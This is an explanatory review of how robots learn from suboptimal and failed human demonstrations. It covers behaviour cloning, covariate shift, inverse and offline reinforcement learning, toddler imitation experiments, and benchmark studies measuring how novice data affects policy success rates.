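# Learning from imperfect and failed demonstrations in robotics

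## What is a demonstration, and how can it fall short of expert?

Learning from demonstration, also known as imitation learning, is a family of methods for teaching a robot a task by showing it what to do instead of programming it. A person performs the task one or more times, sensors record each attempt, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a rule for acting. The field was already more than thirty years old when Chernova and Thomaz (2014) surveyed it in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*. The approach is appealing because most people can load a dishwasher, but very few could define a well-loaded one in code or as a numerical score.

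Most of these methods assume that the teacher is an expert who supplies optimal, or at least good, behaviour, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly. But many teachers are novices, without training in robotics or in the control device, who drop things and take indirect routes. A suboptimal demonstration reaches the goal, but slowly, clumsily or with too little safety margin. A failed demonstration does not reach the goal, or it breaks a safety requirement such as avoiding collisions. Non-expert data consists of suboptimal and failed demonstrations, partial attempts and undirected play.

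### Showing a robot a task

The most direct way to teach a robot arm to pick up a cup from a table and put it on a shelf is to take hold of the arm and move it through the motion while its motors cancel out its weight. Roboticists call this kinesthetic teaching. Chernova and Thomaz point out that it largely removes the correspondence problem, the mismatch between the teacher's body and senses and the robot's, because the robot's own joints make every recorded motion. The arm can log contact forces as well as positions, according to *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025), a survey of robots that must control how hard they push. The survey also warns that guiding the arm is tiring and that rough handling can damage delicate sensors.

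In teleoperation, a person steers the robot arm from a distance with a joystick, a tracked hand or a wearable suit. This keeps people out of the arm's reach, but they have to express every motion through the device. With a joystick, one fluid turn of the wrist becomes a series of separate shifts and rotations.

The teacher can also put the cup on the shelf with their own hand, without using the robot, while cameras or body sensors record the movement. *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024) recommends this passive observation for large-scale data collection, since it is safe and easy for the teacher. Learning from the recordings is harder, because they contain no robot actions and a human hand neither looks nor bends like a gripper. Someone has to build a way to translate the hand's movements into the robot's.

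The teaching method affects how competent the teacher appears. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach an arm three tasks by hand guidance, joystick and hand gestures, then had the arm replay every recording. Five of the eight had never guided an arm by hand. For picking up a peg, joystick recordings replayed successfully 99.2% of the time and hand-guided ones 88.0%. For wrapping a cable around a fixture, hand guidance did better, at 58.1% compared with 53.1% for the joystick. Most failures came from slips in execution, such as poor grasps, rather than from misunderstanding the task. With eight participants, a gap of five points is weak evidence for either device. Still, some demonstrations that seem to show a bad teacher probably result from a device that doesn't suit the task.

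### State, action, policy, reward and value

Whatever the method, a demonstration is usually recorded as a sequence of states and actions. A state describes the situation at one instant, such as the joint angles, the gripper opening and the position of the cup. Strictly, a camera image is only an observation of the state, since the gripper may hide the cup, but much of the literature calls both "states". An action is the command for the next instant, for example "move up one centimetre and keep the gripper closed". At ten commands a second, a twenty-second attempt yields 200 state-action pairs.

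A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. Researchers write it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, and usually implement it as a neural network.

A reward function is a numerical score of states or actions that stands for what the task is meant to achieve. For the cup it might give 1 at the moment the cup stands upright on the shelf with the gripper open, and 0 at every other moment, with a deduction for hitting anything. A value function estimates the total future reward from a state:

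V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and a robot that always succeeds, a state ten steps before the reward has a value of about 0.90, and a state a hundred steps before it about 0.37. If the robot holds the cup by its rim and drops it half the time, the value halves. The reward at that moment is 0 whether the grip is firm or about to fail, so the two states differ only in value. A second version of the value function, Q(s, a), gives the value of taking action a in state s.

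Demonstrations normally contain no rewards. The robot gets a record of what the person did, with nothing attached about how well it went.

### Behaviour cloning copies whatever is there

The simplest way to use such a record is behaviour cloning, which treats the demonstrated action as the correct answer for its state and trains the policy to reproduce it. If θ stands for the adjustable weights of the network, training looks for the θ that makes this sum as large as possible:

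Σ log π_θ(a | s), over all recorded pairs (s, a)

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives it from the probability that the learned policy would produce the demonstrations. The derivation treats the pairs as independent, so this probability is a product with one term per pair, and its logarithm is a sum.

The formula has no term for whether the cup ends up on the shelf, and it gives every recorded pair the same weight, whether the pair comes from a neat placement or a blunder. Suppose ten demonstrations pass through the same state, with the cup just below the edge of the shelf. In seven of them the person lifts the cup, and in three the person pushes forward too soon and hits the edge. If p is the probability that the policy assigns to lifting, the sum is 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.7, so the policy that best fits the data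 still hits the shelf three times in ten.

Where actions are continuous, many systems predict one action and minimise its squared distance from the demonstrated ones, so the best prediction is the average. If seven people raise the cup by five centimetres and three do not raise it at all, the average is three and a half. When the cup must rise four centimetres to clear a shelf edge, the robot will hit the edge every time, even though most of the teachers cleared it.

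Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, write each demonstrated action as the intended action plus an error. The loss should sum over the intended actions, but the dataset contains only the demonstrated ones. With a squared-distance loss, random jitter that averages to zero cancels out given enough recordings. However, the policy learns any consistent bias, such as overshooting because the joystick lags, and more data with the same bias only reinforces it.

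### Covariate shift

Cloning has a second weakness, which remains even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. The policy trains on states that the demonstrator visited, but when it runs by itself, its own actions determine which states come next. If the gripper closes a few millimetres off centre, for example, the cup hangs at a slight tilt that no recording shows, so the next action is partly a guess and may tilt the cup further. This mismatch between the states in training and the states in use is called covariate shift. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that also uses the example of a misaligned grasp, notes that a low error on the recorded data does not guarantee success in a rollout (a run of the trained policy on the task).

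*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. A policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps, because it may err at any step and one mistake may cause mistakes at every later step. In the 200-step cup task, a policy with an error rate of one in a thousand would average 0.2 mistakes per attempt if mistakes didn't cause further mistakes, but the bound allows up to 40.

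The quadratic bound is a worst case, and a policy that soon returns to familiar states does far better. But the bound applies to settings with a finite set of discrete actions, whereas robot arms have continuous ones. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable. Expert data that cover the surrounding states well avoid this problem.

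Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), deliberately collects that coverage. The robot runs its current policy, an expert labels the states it reached by giving the right action for each, and the robot retrains on the enlarged dataset. This helps little when the only available teacher is a novice, because the novice's labels are as doubtful as the demonstrations.

### Other ways to learn from the recordings

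Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour, then looks for a policy that scores well on it. For the cup, the algorithm might learn how much weight to give the cup's height, tilt and distance from the shelf. It typically alternates between adjusting the reward to better explain the demonstrations and adjusting the policy to earn more of that reward. The learned reward can carry over to a shelf of a different height, where copied motions would miss. However, many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration. Algorithms therefore need an extra rule for choosing among the candidates. Gammelli and colleagues describe one common choice, maximum entropy, as preferring the reward that requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data.

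Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from stored data with rewards, without new trials. Many versions estimate an action's value, Q(s, a), as the reward that followed it plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The data don't have to come from someone skilled. In principle, the robot can combine a clean grasp from one recording with a clean placement from another, even if both attempts went wrong elsewhere. However, the action that looks best may be one that nobody tried. The network's estimate of its value is then extrapolated from other data, and without new trials an estimate that is too high goes uncorrected.

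A diffusion policy generates actions by removing noise step by step. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to a demonstrated motion and teaches a network to predict that noise from the noisy motion and the current state. To act, the robot starts with pure noise and gradually subtracts the noise the network predicts until a usable movement remains, such as the next second of the gripper's path. Such a policy can represent several ways of doing the same task. If half the demonstrators move a cup past a bottle on the left and half on the right, the policy can pick a side, whereas averaging their paths would steer the cup into the bottle. In its basic form, this is still cloning, so the policy also learns to reproduce mistakes that recur in the data. *PredActor* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, cites methods that fine-tune diffusion policies with rewards afterwards.

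### Five kinds of imperfect data

Two questions do most of the sorting: did the cup end up where it should, and was anyone trying to put it there?

Some attempts succeed but are inefficient. For example, the cup reaches the shelf after a long arc, two pauses and some unnecessary wrist movements. Novices, half-trained policies and overcautious scripts all produce many attempts like this. The input device also affects efficiency. In the study by Vanc and colleagues, wrapping the cable took more than a minute on average by joystick and about 24 seconds by hand guidance.

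Other demonstrations are successful but unsafe. The robot delivers the cup, but on the way its elbow passes a finger's width from a glass. That near miss makes the demonstration suboptimal. If the elbow had hit the glass, the demonstration would count as failed even if the cup had arrived. People, including experts in a hurry, can produce unsafe demonstrations when they watch the gripper and forget the rest of the arm. A policy rewarded only for success can produce them too.

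A demonstration can fail despite an honest attempt, as when the cup slips out of the gripper or lands on its side. Sagheb and Losey trace human errors to physically hard tasks, wandering attention, and control devices with delays or confusing mappings. Because the person wanted the right outcome, much of the motion is still directed towards it. A recording of a robot's failed rollout can look the same, but the robot's errors come from gaps and flaws in its training. No person intended the individual movements, so a method that infers intentions from human failures may not work on the rollout.

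Deliberately wrong data can come from a person who sets the cup down beside the shelf to show what not to do, or from a saboteur. Programs can also generate such data in bulk. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018) used demonstrations from a trained agent and replaced some of its actions with those that its value function ranked lowest, producing datasets with 30%, 50% and 80% imperfect data. This makes experiments easy to control, but people do not fail by choosing the worst available action at random moments. Staged failures may not resemble accidents either, because people can stage only the mistakes they think of.

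The last kind is partial or undirected. A recording may break off with the cup in mid-air, or someone may pick the cup up, turn it over, push it around and put it down with no task in mind, which researchers call play. Such data can come from interrupted sessions, recordings made for other tasks, and robots moving at random. Play records how cups move when something pushes them, and it is not a failed attempt at a task.

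A single file can mix these kinds. If the cup slips at step 150, the reach and grasp before it may have been perfect, or the grasp may have made the slip inevitable. Working out which moments caused the outcome is called credit assignment, and labeling the whole file "failed" does not identify them.

*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Cao, 2022) divides the data differently, mainly by whose body produced them: suboptimal demonstrations on the robot itself, "cross-domain" ones from a different body whose movements still have a counterpart on the robot, and "infeasible" ones that the robot could not carry out. These categories overlap with the five kinds. For example, a film of a person dropping a cup is an honest failure that also comes from a body other than the robot's.

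## Why learn from people who do the task badly?

There are four reasons to keep bad demonstrations, even though behaviour cloning reproduces a teacher's mistakes along with the good moves. Good demonstrations can be expensive to collect, and some people cannot give any, so a robot may have to learn from bad ones. Bad demonstrations are also worth having when an expert is available, because experts rarely enter dangerous states and a failed attempt still contains evidence of what the person wanted.

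### The price of an expert

Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, draw attention to the time a person needs to master a task before demonstrating it, which robotics papers seldom report. People need almost no time to learn to move an object or wash a surface. But experimenters who want demonstrations of helicopter aerobatics, catching a ball in a cup or riding a unicycle must either pay a trained expert or practise until they can do it themselves. Those who practise usually discard the recordings of their failures, although they have already spent the time producing them.

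Failed demonstrations may be easy to collect, but a robot that has seen only failures has to find the successful motion through its own trials, which take time and can damage the robot or its surroundings. Grollman and Billard expect a trade-off between the teacher's skill, the number of demonstrations, the learning time and the quality of the result. They compare it to choosing between doing a job yourself and hiring a professional, but do not quantify either option. Collecting failures would make no sense for a task like putting a cup on a shelf, where a few clean demonstrations are easy to get. The ease of collecting failures matters mainly when people find the task hard or the failures have already been recorded.

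Hiring an expert does not guarantee clean data either. *R³* (2026), a paper on training robots to reason in words, includes recordings in which an expert gives a robot step-by-step instructions for moving blocks. In one, the expert asks for the blue cube, but the robot accidentally pushes a blue moon, which happens to complete the task. In another, the robot moves the wrong moon, and the expert has to correct this at the next step. Two examples are too few to show how often such errors occur, and the robot made both mistakes, not the expert. Still, a learner that took the first recording at face value would attribute an accidental success to the expert's instruction.

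### People who cannot do the task

People may want a robot's help with a task because they cannot do it themselves. A wheelchair user who keeps scraping door frames has much to gain from automatic steering but little chance of recording a clean run through a doorway. Grollman and Billard note that if a method can learn only from successful demonstrations, the user must first learn the skill or pay someone who has it. *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2021) proposes that wheelchair users record their own attempts and rank them for safety. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) addresses the related problem of a demonstrator who is more constrained than the robot.

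Somebody else can usually do the task well when the user can't. A wheelchair manufacturer could hire a skilled driver once and give every customer the resulting policy. This would generally work well for driving through doorways, but less well for anything that varies with the user, such as how close to a wall still feels safe. Even then, users could rank an expert's drives instead of their own. So a user's inability alone justifies learning from bad demonstrations only when no capable substitute exists, or when the substitute's body, chair or home differs too much from the user's.

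The attempts also have to be good enough to learn from. Grollman and Billard limit their proposal to "non-catastrophic" failures. Someone who can barely move the joystick may produce recordings shaped more by the joystick than by the task. Somebody must also recognise when the robot succeeds. This is usually easier, because a person who cannot land the ball in the cup can still see whether it went in.

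### Where experts rarely go

A good driver steers the chair through the middle of the doorway. Hours of such driving may never show the chair two centimetres from the frame and turning towards it. A robot trained on that data may still end up there because of covariate shift, with no example to follow. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies this as a key limitation of training mainly on successful runs. Its method uses failures only to estimate the value of states and actions, and trains the policy only on successful demonstrations. A collision can therefore lower the estimated value of the states and actions that led to it, but the policy is never trained to copy it.

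This is a better argument than cost, because more of the same expert data would not fill the gap. An expert might fill it, though, by deliberately starting beside the door frame and steering away, which would give the robot both the dangerous state and a correct action. A recorded collision gives the state but a wrong action. Failures are therefore most useful where staging a recovery would be too difficult or risky, or where nobody had thought of the danger until a novice ran into it. Novice data has gaps too, since the worst accidents, such as a wheelchair going down a staircase, are probably as rare in it as in expert data.

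### Three uses of a failed attempt

The argument from intent applies even to tasks that are cheap, safe and easy for an expert. Grollman and Billard give three ways in which a failed attempt can guide a robot:

- It is an example of what not to do, so the robot should avoid repeating it.
- It indicates what the person thinks success looks like, so the robot should try something nearby.
- Several attempts together indicate how widely to search. Where they differ a lot the robot should explore further, and where they agree it should stay close.

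Suppose someone tries five times to hang a cup on a hook and misses each time. The person always approaches from the front at the same height, but tilts the cup by anywhere from 10 to 40 degrees. The robot should keep the approach, vary the tilt, and skip the five tilts that failed. Grollman and Billard's algorithm does this with a probability distribution that dips at the demonstrated motion and rises around it.

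Each use depends on an assumption that can fail. Avoiding the whole motion discards its good parts, which make up most of it in the hook example. Searching nearby helps only if the person has roughly the right idea. Someone who keeps pushing a door that opens towards them will lead the robot to search in the wrong place. Close agreement between attempts can come from habit or a lagging joystick as easily as from well-founded confidence. The second use has the best support in Grollman and Billard's harder simulated tasks, where searching around the person's last attempt generally did better than their more elaborate ways of avoiding the failures.

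### Meltzoff's experiments with toddlers

Grollman and Billard took encouragement from evidence that people can learn a task after watching only failures. One of the studies they cite is by Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*. He built five objects that no child could have seen before:

- a dumbbell-shaped toy that pulls apart
- a box with a recessed button and a stick for pressing it
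- a loop that hangs over a prong
- a string of beads that fits into a cylinder
- a plastic square with a hole that fits over a peg

Forty 18-month-olds took part, ten in each of four groups. One group watched an adult perform the intended act three times with each object. Another watched him try and fail three times, without any word or expression of disappointment. A third watched him handle the objects for as long without attempting the act, and the last group saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

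Children who had seen only failures produced the intended act in 80% of trials, compared with 76% after the full demonstration. The rate was 20% after mere handling and 24% with no demonstration. Children in the failure group took 5.1 seconds on average, compared with 4.0 after the full demonstration, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A second experiment, with 60 other children of the same age, used only the dumbbell. Half of them watched a person's hands slip off its ends, and half watched mechanical pincers make closely matched movements. Both groups watched almost the whole time. Afterwards, 60% of the first group pulled the toy apart, but only 10% of the second did. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers understand people, but not inanimate things, as having goals.

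The adult staged his failures, and they were unusually informative. With the box, for instance, he brought the stick down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high, so his misses surrounded the target. This matters for robotics because a novice whose joystick lags may miss on the same side every time.

### Do the objects give the act away?

A toddler who sees beads touch the rim of a cylinder may put them inside because they fit, without thinking about what the adult wanted. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, tested this explanation with replicas of Meltzoff's objects. In their first experiment, some children saw only the start and end states, while a cardboard screen hid the action between them. In the second, some saw the adult hold the parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and then put them back (he held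 the dumbbell still because it is a single piece). Each experiment had four groups of ten children, aged about 19 months in the first and 17 months in the second. The researchers recorded whether each child produced the intended act within 20 seconds and whether it was the child's first act.

| What the children saw | Experiment 1: within 20 s | Experiment 1: first action | Experiment 2: within 20 s | Experiment 2: first action |
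|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Start and end states only | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 48% | 28% |
| Objects handled without the act | 25% | 12% | – | – |

Children who saw failed attempts were reliably more likely to produce the intended act within 20 seconds than children who saw the objects handled, but not than children who saw the start and end states or the parts held close together. Children who saw the full demonstration were clearly more likely than any other group to produce the act as their first action. Huang and colleagues argue that a child who understood the goal should have gone straight for it, whereas most children in the failure groups did something else first. Meltzoff's impression from his own videotapes had been that children produced the act directly,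 without trial and error.

These results weaken Meltzoff's interpretation without refuting it. With ten children per group, a real difference could easily go undetected. The start-and-end display also shows children the finished result, which failed attempts do not, so the two groups could reach similar scores by different reasoning. An adult who holds a loop in front of a prong for ten seconds may also well look like someone about to hang it there.

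Huang and Charman (2005), in *Gradations of emulation learning in infants' imitation of actions on objects*, came closer to separating the explanations. They filmed failed attempts and digitally erased the person, so that a stick rose by itself, moved to the box and missed the button. Infants of about 17 months still produced the intended act in 56% of trials, against 16% for a group in an earlier experiment who had seen only the objects at rest. However, none of the ten infants pulled the dumbbell apart as their first action. The dumbbell stays in one piece throughout a failed attempt, so its motion doesn't show that it can separate. Meltzoff tested the mechanical device only with the dumbbell, so his contrast between person and machine rests on the object whose motion reveals the least about the intended act.

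Young children sometimes complete a robot's failed actions, as they do a person's. *Development of Mentalizing and Communication* (Itakura, 2008) describes an experiment in which two-year-olds watched videos of a robot failing with three similar sets of objects. They completed the robot's intended acts only if it had made eye contact with an adult in the video. This fits the idea that children attribute goals to anything that behaves socially, but the eye contact may simply have directed their attention.

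Other replications are mixed. Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), in *Re-enacting intended acts*, reproduced the effect at 18 months but not at 12. According to research that Reschke (2020) summarises, infants can tell complete from incomplete actions by 10 months, so they seem to notice that an action is unfinished before they know how to finish it. Bellagamba, Laghi and colleagues (2012), in *Re-enactment of intended acts from a video presentation*, found that 18- and 24-month-olds seldom completed failed acts they had seen on video, a result in tension with Huang and Charman's success using video at a younger age. In a later handbook chapter, Meltzoff and Williamson still hold that infants infer unfulfilled goals from intentional human action.

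It is fairly well established that toddlers can complete an act after seeing it fail, but the reason is still disputed, and it affects what a robot would need. If the children infer what the person intended, the robot needs a model of what people want, and its own failed rollouts, which nobody intended, would be poor data to learn from. If they infer the goal from the objects, the robot needs to know how things fit together, and a failed rollout that brings the beads to the rim could be as useful as a person's attempt. Either way, the toddlers already had a year and a half of experience with people and objects, which a policy trained only on failures lacks.

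### Which part was wrong?

All four arguments face the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which parts of an attempt caused its outcome. Suppose an attempt has ten parts, each either right or wrong, and succeeds only if all ten are right. A success shows that every part was right, but a failure rules out only one of the 2¹⁰ possible combinations and leaves the other 1,023. Real tasks can tolerate more mistakes than this, and the way an attempt fails often helps identify which parts went wrong, though an early error may only show up later.

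More attempts do not necessarily show where the robot should search. Grollman and Billard point out that if a person's failures cluster around one motion, the person may believe that success is close, or may have exhausted that region, in which case the robot should search elsewhere. The recordings look the same in both cases. A reward function could resolve this by scoring each new trial, but a user who can easily tell a better failure from a worse one may not be able to write such a function. Grollman and Billard therefore suggest that a person watch the robot's trials and grade each as "better", "worse" or "no change". These grades apply to whole attempts, however, so if the robot changes both its grip and its approach and the person grades the trial "better", the grade does not indicate which change helped.

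## How much do novice demonstrations harm a policy that copies them?

Behaviour cloning does no credit assignment, so it copies a demonstration's good and bad moments alike. The resulting harm varies widely. On a real robot arm, replacing a fifth of the expert demonstrations with novices' attempts cut the success rate from 100% to between 0 and 20%. But in a common simulated benchmark, adding the least skilled operators' demonstrations to those of the best improved some policies.

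### Swapping out a fifth of the expert data

The most direct evidence of harm comes from *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations* (Sojib and Begum, 2024). Fifteen people with no robotics experience steered an arm by turning and tilting an Android phone. Twelve taught three simulated tasks: lifting a block (Lift), moving a can into a bin (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). Five taught a real arm to close a drawer and to drop a spoon into a coffee cup. Sojib and Begum report 1,200 demonstrations in the resulting dataset, Layman V1.0, but their per-person counts add up to 1,100.

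They distinguish three types of error. In Type 1, the person struggles with the phone and goes off course but eventually completes the task. In Type 2, the person fails, sometimes only at the last moment. In Type 3, the person makes the error deliberately, for instance by picking up the spoon neatly and then throwing it on the table. Sojib, acting as the expert, staged the Type 3 errors for the simulated tasks, and novices staged some of the Type 3 errors on the real arm.

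For each task, Sojib and Begum trained a policy on 70 to 150 expert demonstrations, then replaced 20% of these with demonstrations containing a single type of error and trained again. They used BC-RNN, a form of behaviour cloning with a recurrent neural network that uses recent states as well as the current one. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | Expert data only | 20% clumsy successes (Type 1) | 20% failures (Type 2) | 20% staged errors (Type 3) |
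|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift (simulated) | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Can (simulated) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Square (simulated) | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Drawer (real) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Spoon (real) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Clumsy but successful demonstrations harmed the policy about as much as failed ones, so deleting only the failures would still leave a serious problem.

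In some cases, the failures also did more damage than their share of the data would explain. Suppose a policy picked one recording at random before each run and copied it as well as the original policy copied the expert. With 20% failures in the data, it would succeed 80% as often as the original policy, which gives rates of 0.79 on Lift, 0.55 on Can and 0.46 on Square. The actual results are close to these rates for Lift, Can and staged errors on Square. But the novices' own failures cut success to half the expected rate on Square and to zero on the drawer. In those cases the bad recordings must have spoiled behaviour that the policy would have learned from the good ones.

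The length of novice demonstrations probably adds to the harm, since behavior cloning weights every state-action pair equally. If novice demonstrations last twice as long as expert ones and make up a fifth of the recordings, they supply a third of the pairs.

Novices' errors did more harm than staged ones in nine of the ten comparisons, all except failures with the spoon. The gaps on Lift and Can are no more than seven points, which could be chance, but those on Square and the drawer are large. An expert staging a failure probably moves as smoothly as in a successful demonstration until the moment of failure, so most of the recording is still worth copying. A novice can make mistakes from the start. Experiments with staged failures may therefore underestimate the harm that real failures do.

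### What else the swap changed

Replacing demonstrations also removes good data, but this seems to explain little of the drop. Performance largely recovered when an automatic filter discarded most of the failed attempts without replacing them, with success rising to 0.90 on Lift, 0.52 on Square and 1.0 on both real tasks.

A bigger problem is that one person, Sojib, recorded all the expert data except the demonstrations for Square, which came from an existing dataset. The novices' recordings therefore differed from the expert's in personal style as well as in skill. Demonstrations from a second expert who habitually approached the can from the other side might also have lowered the success rate, but the experiment did not include any for comparison.

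The number of real-robot trials is also unclear. Sojib and Begum describe each success rate as an average over three sets of 50 runs, but give no separate count for the real arm. All the real-robot rates are multiples of 0.1, which would fit ten trials each. With ten trials, a fall from 1.0 to 0.0 is far too large to be chance, but the differences between 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 on the spoon task are too small to distinguish from chance.

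### Adding less skilled operators instead

Weaker data helped in robomimic, the benchmark from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Six people steered simulated arms with smartphones and recorded 50 demonstrations each for tasks that included Can and Square. Mandlekar and colleagues classed two operators as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse". The worse operators still completed the tasks, but on Square they took 357 time steps on average, compared with 185 for the better ones.

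The next table gives success rates in percent for two kinds of policy. Plain cloning uses only the current state, while BC-RNN also uses the recent past.

| Training data | Can, plain cloning | Can, BC-RNN | Square, plain cloning | Square, BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 worse | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| 100 okay | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| 100 better | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 100 okay + 100 worse | 74.7 | 98.7 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
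| 100 better + 100 worse | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |

With equal amounts of data, policies that copy skilled demonstrators clearly do better than those that copy novices. But when Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 "worse" demonstrations to 100 "better" ones, the success rate on the Square task fell 12 points for plain cloning and rose seven for BC-RNN, a recurrent policy. Adding 100 "okay" demonstrations instead brought BC-RNN to 74.0%, barely above the 73.3% it reached with the worse ones. Memory may help because the last few states often show whether the person is moving on or hesitating before another try, which a single state does not.

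These success rates are somewhat inflated because Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy every 50 rounds of training and reported its best result. Testing that often would be impractical with a real robot. When they instead chose the final version of the policy, or the version that best predicted held-out data, success rates were 10% to 100% lower in relative terms.

They also built a small dataset, Can-Paired, to isolate the effect of failure. One experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, first putting the can in the bin and then tossing it out of the robot's reach. Trained on all 200 demonstrations, BC-RNN succeeded in 70% of runs and plain cloning in 64%. BC-RNN gets close to 100% when trained on a hundred good demonstrations alone, so the tosses did harm. Two standard offline reinforcement learning algorithms did worse, with BCQ reaching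 45% and CQL 6%, even though they receive a reward for success and so should be able to tell the two kinds of demonstration apart. The result is weak evidence about novices, because a skilled operator staged the failures and handled the can identically until the toss.

### Slow, or actually worse?

In robomimic, policies trained on the worse operators' demonstrations score lower partly because those operators were slow. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) retrained BC-RNN on the same recordings and varied how long the robot had to finish. Within the benchmark's 25-second limit, policies trained on 100 demonstrations of Square from the worse operators succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 55% for the better operators' data. With 100 seconds, the rates were 52% and 57%. The policies had learned the operators' slowness too, and the shorter limit counted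 late successes as failures.

Guo and colleagues also expressed the gap as the ratio of worse to better demonstrations needed for the same performance. Under the 25-second limit, about 62 worse demonstrations of Square are as useful as 40 better ones, a ratio of 1.55. Raising the limit to 100 seconds lowers the ratio to 1.11. On Can, the ratio falls only from 1.88 to 1.61, so the time limit doesn't explain most of the difference on that task.

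Their result on mixed sets is the most useful one for interpreting Layman V1.0. If each demonstration were as useful in a mixed set as it is among recordings from its own group, a set split evenly between better and worse demonstrations would need 1.22 times as many demonstrations as an all-better set to perform equally well on Square. It needed 13% more than that. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, the mixed set did worse than the all-worse set, at 47% compared with 52%. The mixed set still needed more demonstrations than expected when long and short recordings had equal weight in training.

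Adding 40 worse demonstrations to 40 better ones nevertheless raised the success rate, by about as much as another 18 better ones would have. Both results can hold because swapping in worse demonstrations makes the data less consistent without adding examples, while adding them gives the policy enough extra examples to outweigh the lost consistency. Using worse demonstrations that already exist costs nothing. If someone has to record them, Guo and colleagues calculate that hiring the worse operators is worthwhile only if they earn less than about a quarter of the better operators' hourly wage, because their demonstrations help less and take nearly twice as long to record.

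Robomimic's worse operators may also not represent real beginners well. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, trained diffusion policies on robomimic and on Layman2, a newer set of 300 demonstrations per task by 15 non-experts. The policies trained on robomimic succeeded in 91% of runs on Can and 87% on Square. Those trained on Layman2 succeeded in 31% and 44%, even though they had more time. When the policies used camera images instead of exact object positions, the Layman2 rates fell to 5% and 21%. Data from novices alone can therefore be close to useless for a policy to copy, even though mixed data from six people of varying skill can be good enough.

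### When successful demonstrations disagree

Inconsistency may be one reason that clumsy successes harm a policy as much as failures do. To isolate its effect, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, used a script instead of people to generate successful simulated demonstrations of grasping and peg insertion. In one condition, the path, contact angle and timing followed a common pattern. In each of the others, the script varied one of the three. Variation lowered the resulting policies' success rate by 70 percentage points on average.

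Each policy learned from only 30 demonstrations, which favours consistent ones. Thirty demonstrations of one path give the policy 30 examples of what to do along it, whereas 30 split evenly among five paths give it only six examples of each, with conflicting actions where the paths cross. Sun and colleagues chose 30 because it was the smallest number that reliably worked, so a policy trained on a larger set might tolerate much more variety.

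Skilled people can be inconsistent with each other too. Guo and colleagues trained some policies on 40 demonstrations from one of robomimic's two better operators, and others on 40 drawn from both. The odds of success were about 1.8 times as high with a single operator. This supports the suspicion that part of the harm in Layman V1.0 came from mixing people rather than from novices' mistakes.

*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) points out that consistency also depends on what the robot's camera records. Suppose a person lowers a cup quickly when they can see that the shelf is clear and slowly when they can't. If the camera does not show the shelf, the recordings contain two different actions for what looks like the same state. Although the person acted consistently, the recordings lack the information the policy needs to choose the right speed.

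Control devices also add variation in demonstration quality. In *Hand2Robot* (2026), a study of demonstrations for home robots, lay users practised with unfamiliar controllers for 15 minutes and then recorded 20 demonstrations with each. The study reports that the quality of this data depended heavily on the individual, but not when people did the task with their own hands. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) found that guiding the robot's arm by hand produced better policies than other ways of demonstrating.

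### Mistakes followed by recoveries

A mistake can be worth recording if the person then corrects it. In *From Virtual Demonstration to Real-World Manipulation Using LSTM and MDN* (Rahmatizadeh, Abolghasemi and colleagues, 2018), one person controlled a virtual gripper with a mouse and keyboard, recording 650 demonstrations of putting a box on a shelf and 1,614 of pushing a box into a marked area. The person missed grasps, bumped into the shelf, dropped the box and pushed it too far, then usually tried again. The researchers kept everything in the training data, including the attempts that never succeeded.

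The trained policy placed the box on the shelf in all 20 virtual trials and pushed it into position in 95%. On a real robot with a different gripper and different friction, the success rates were 80% for placing and 60% for pushing. The policy also retried after errors, which it could not have learned from a demonstrator who never missed. For example, if the gripper slid past the box without moving it, the robot tried again closer to the centre.

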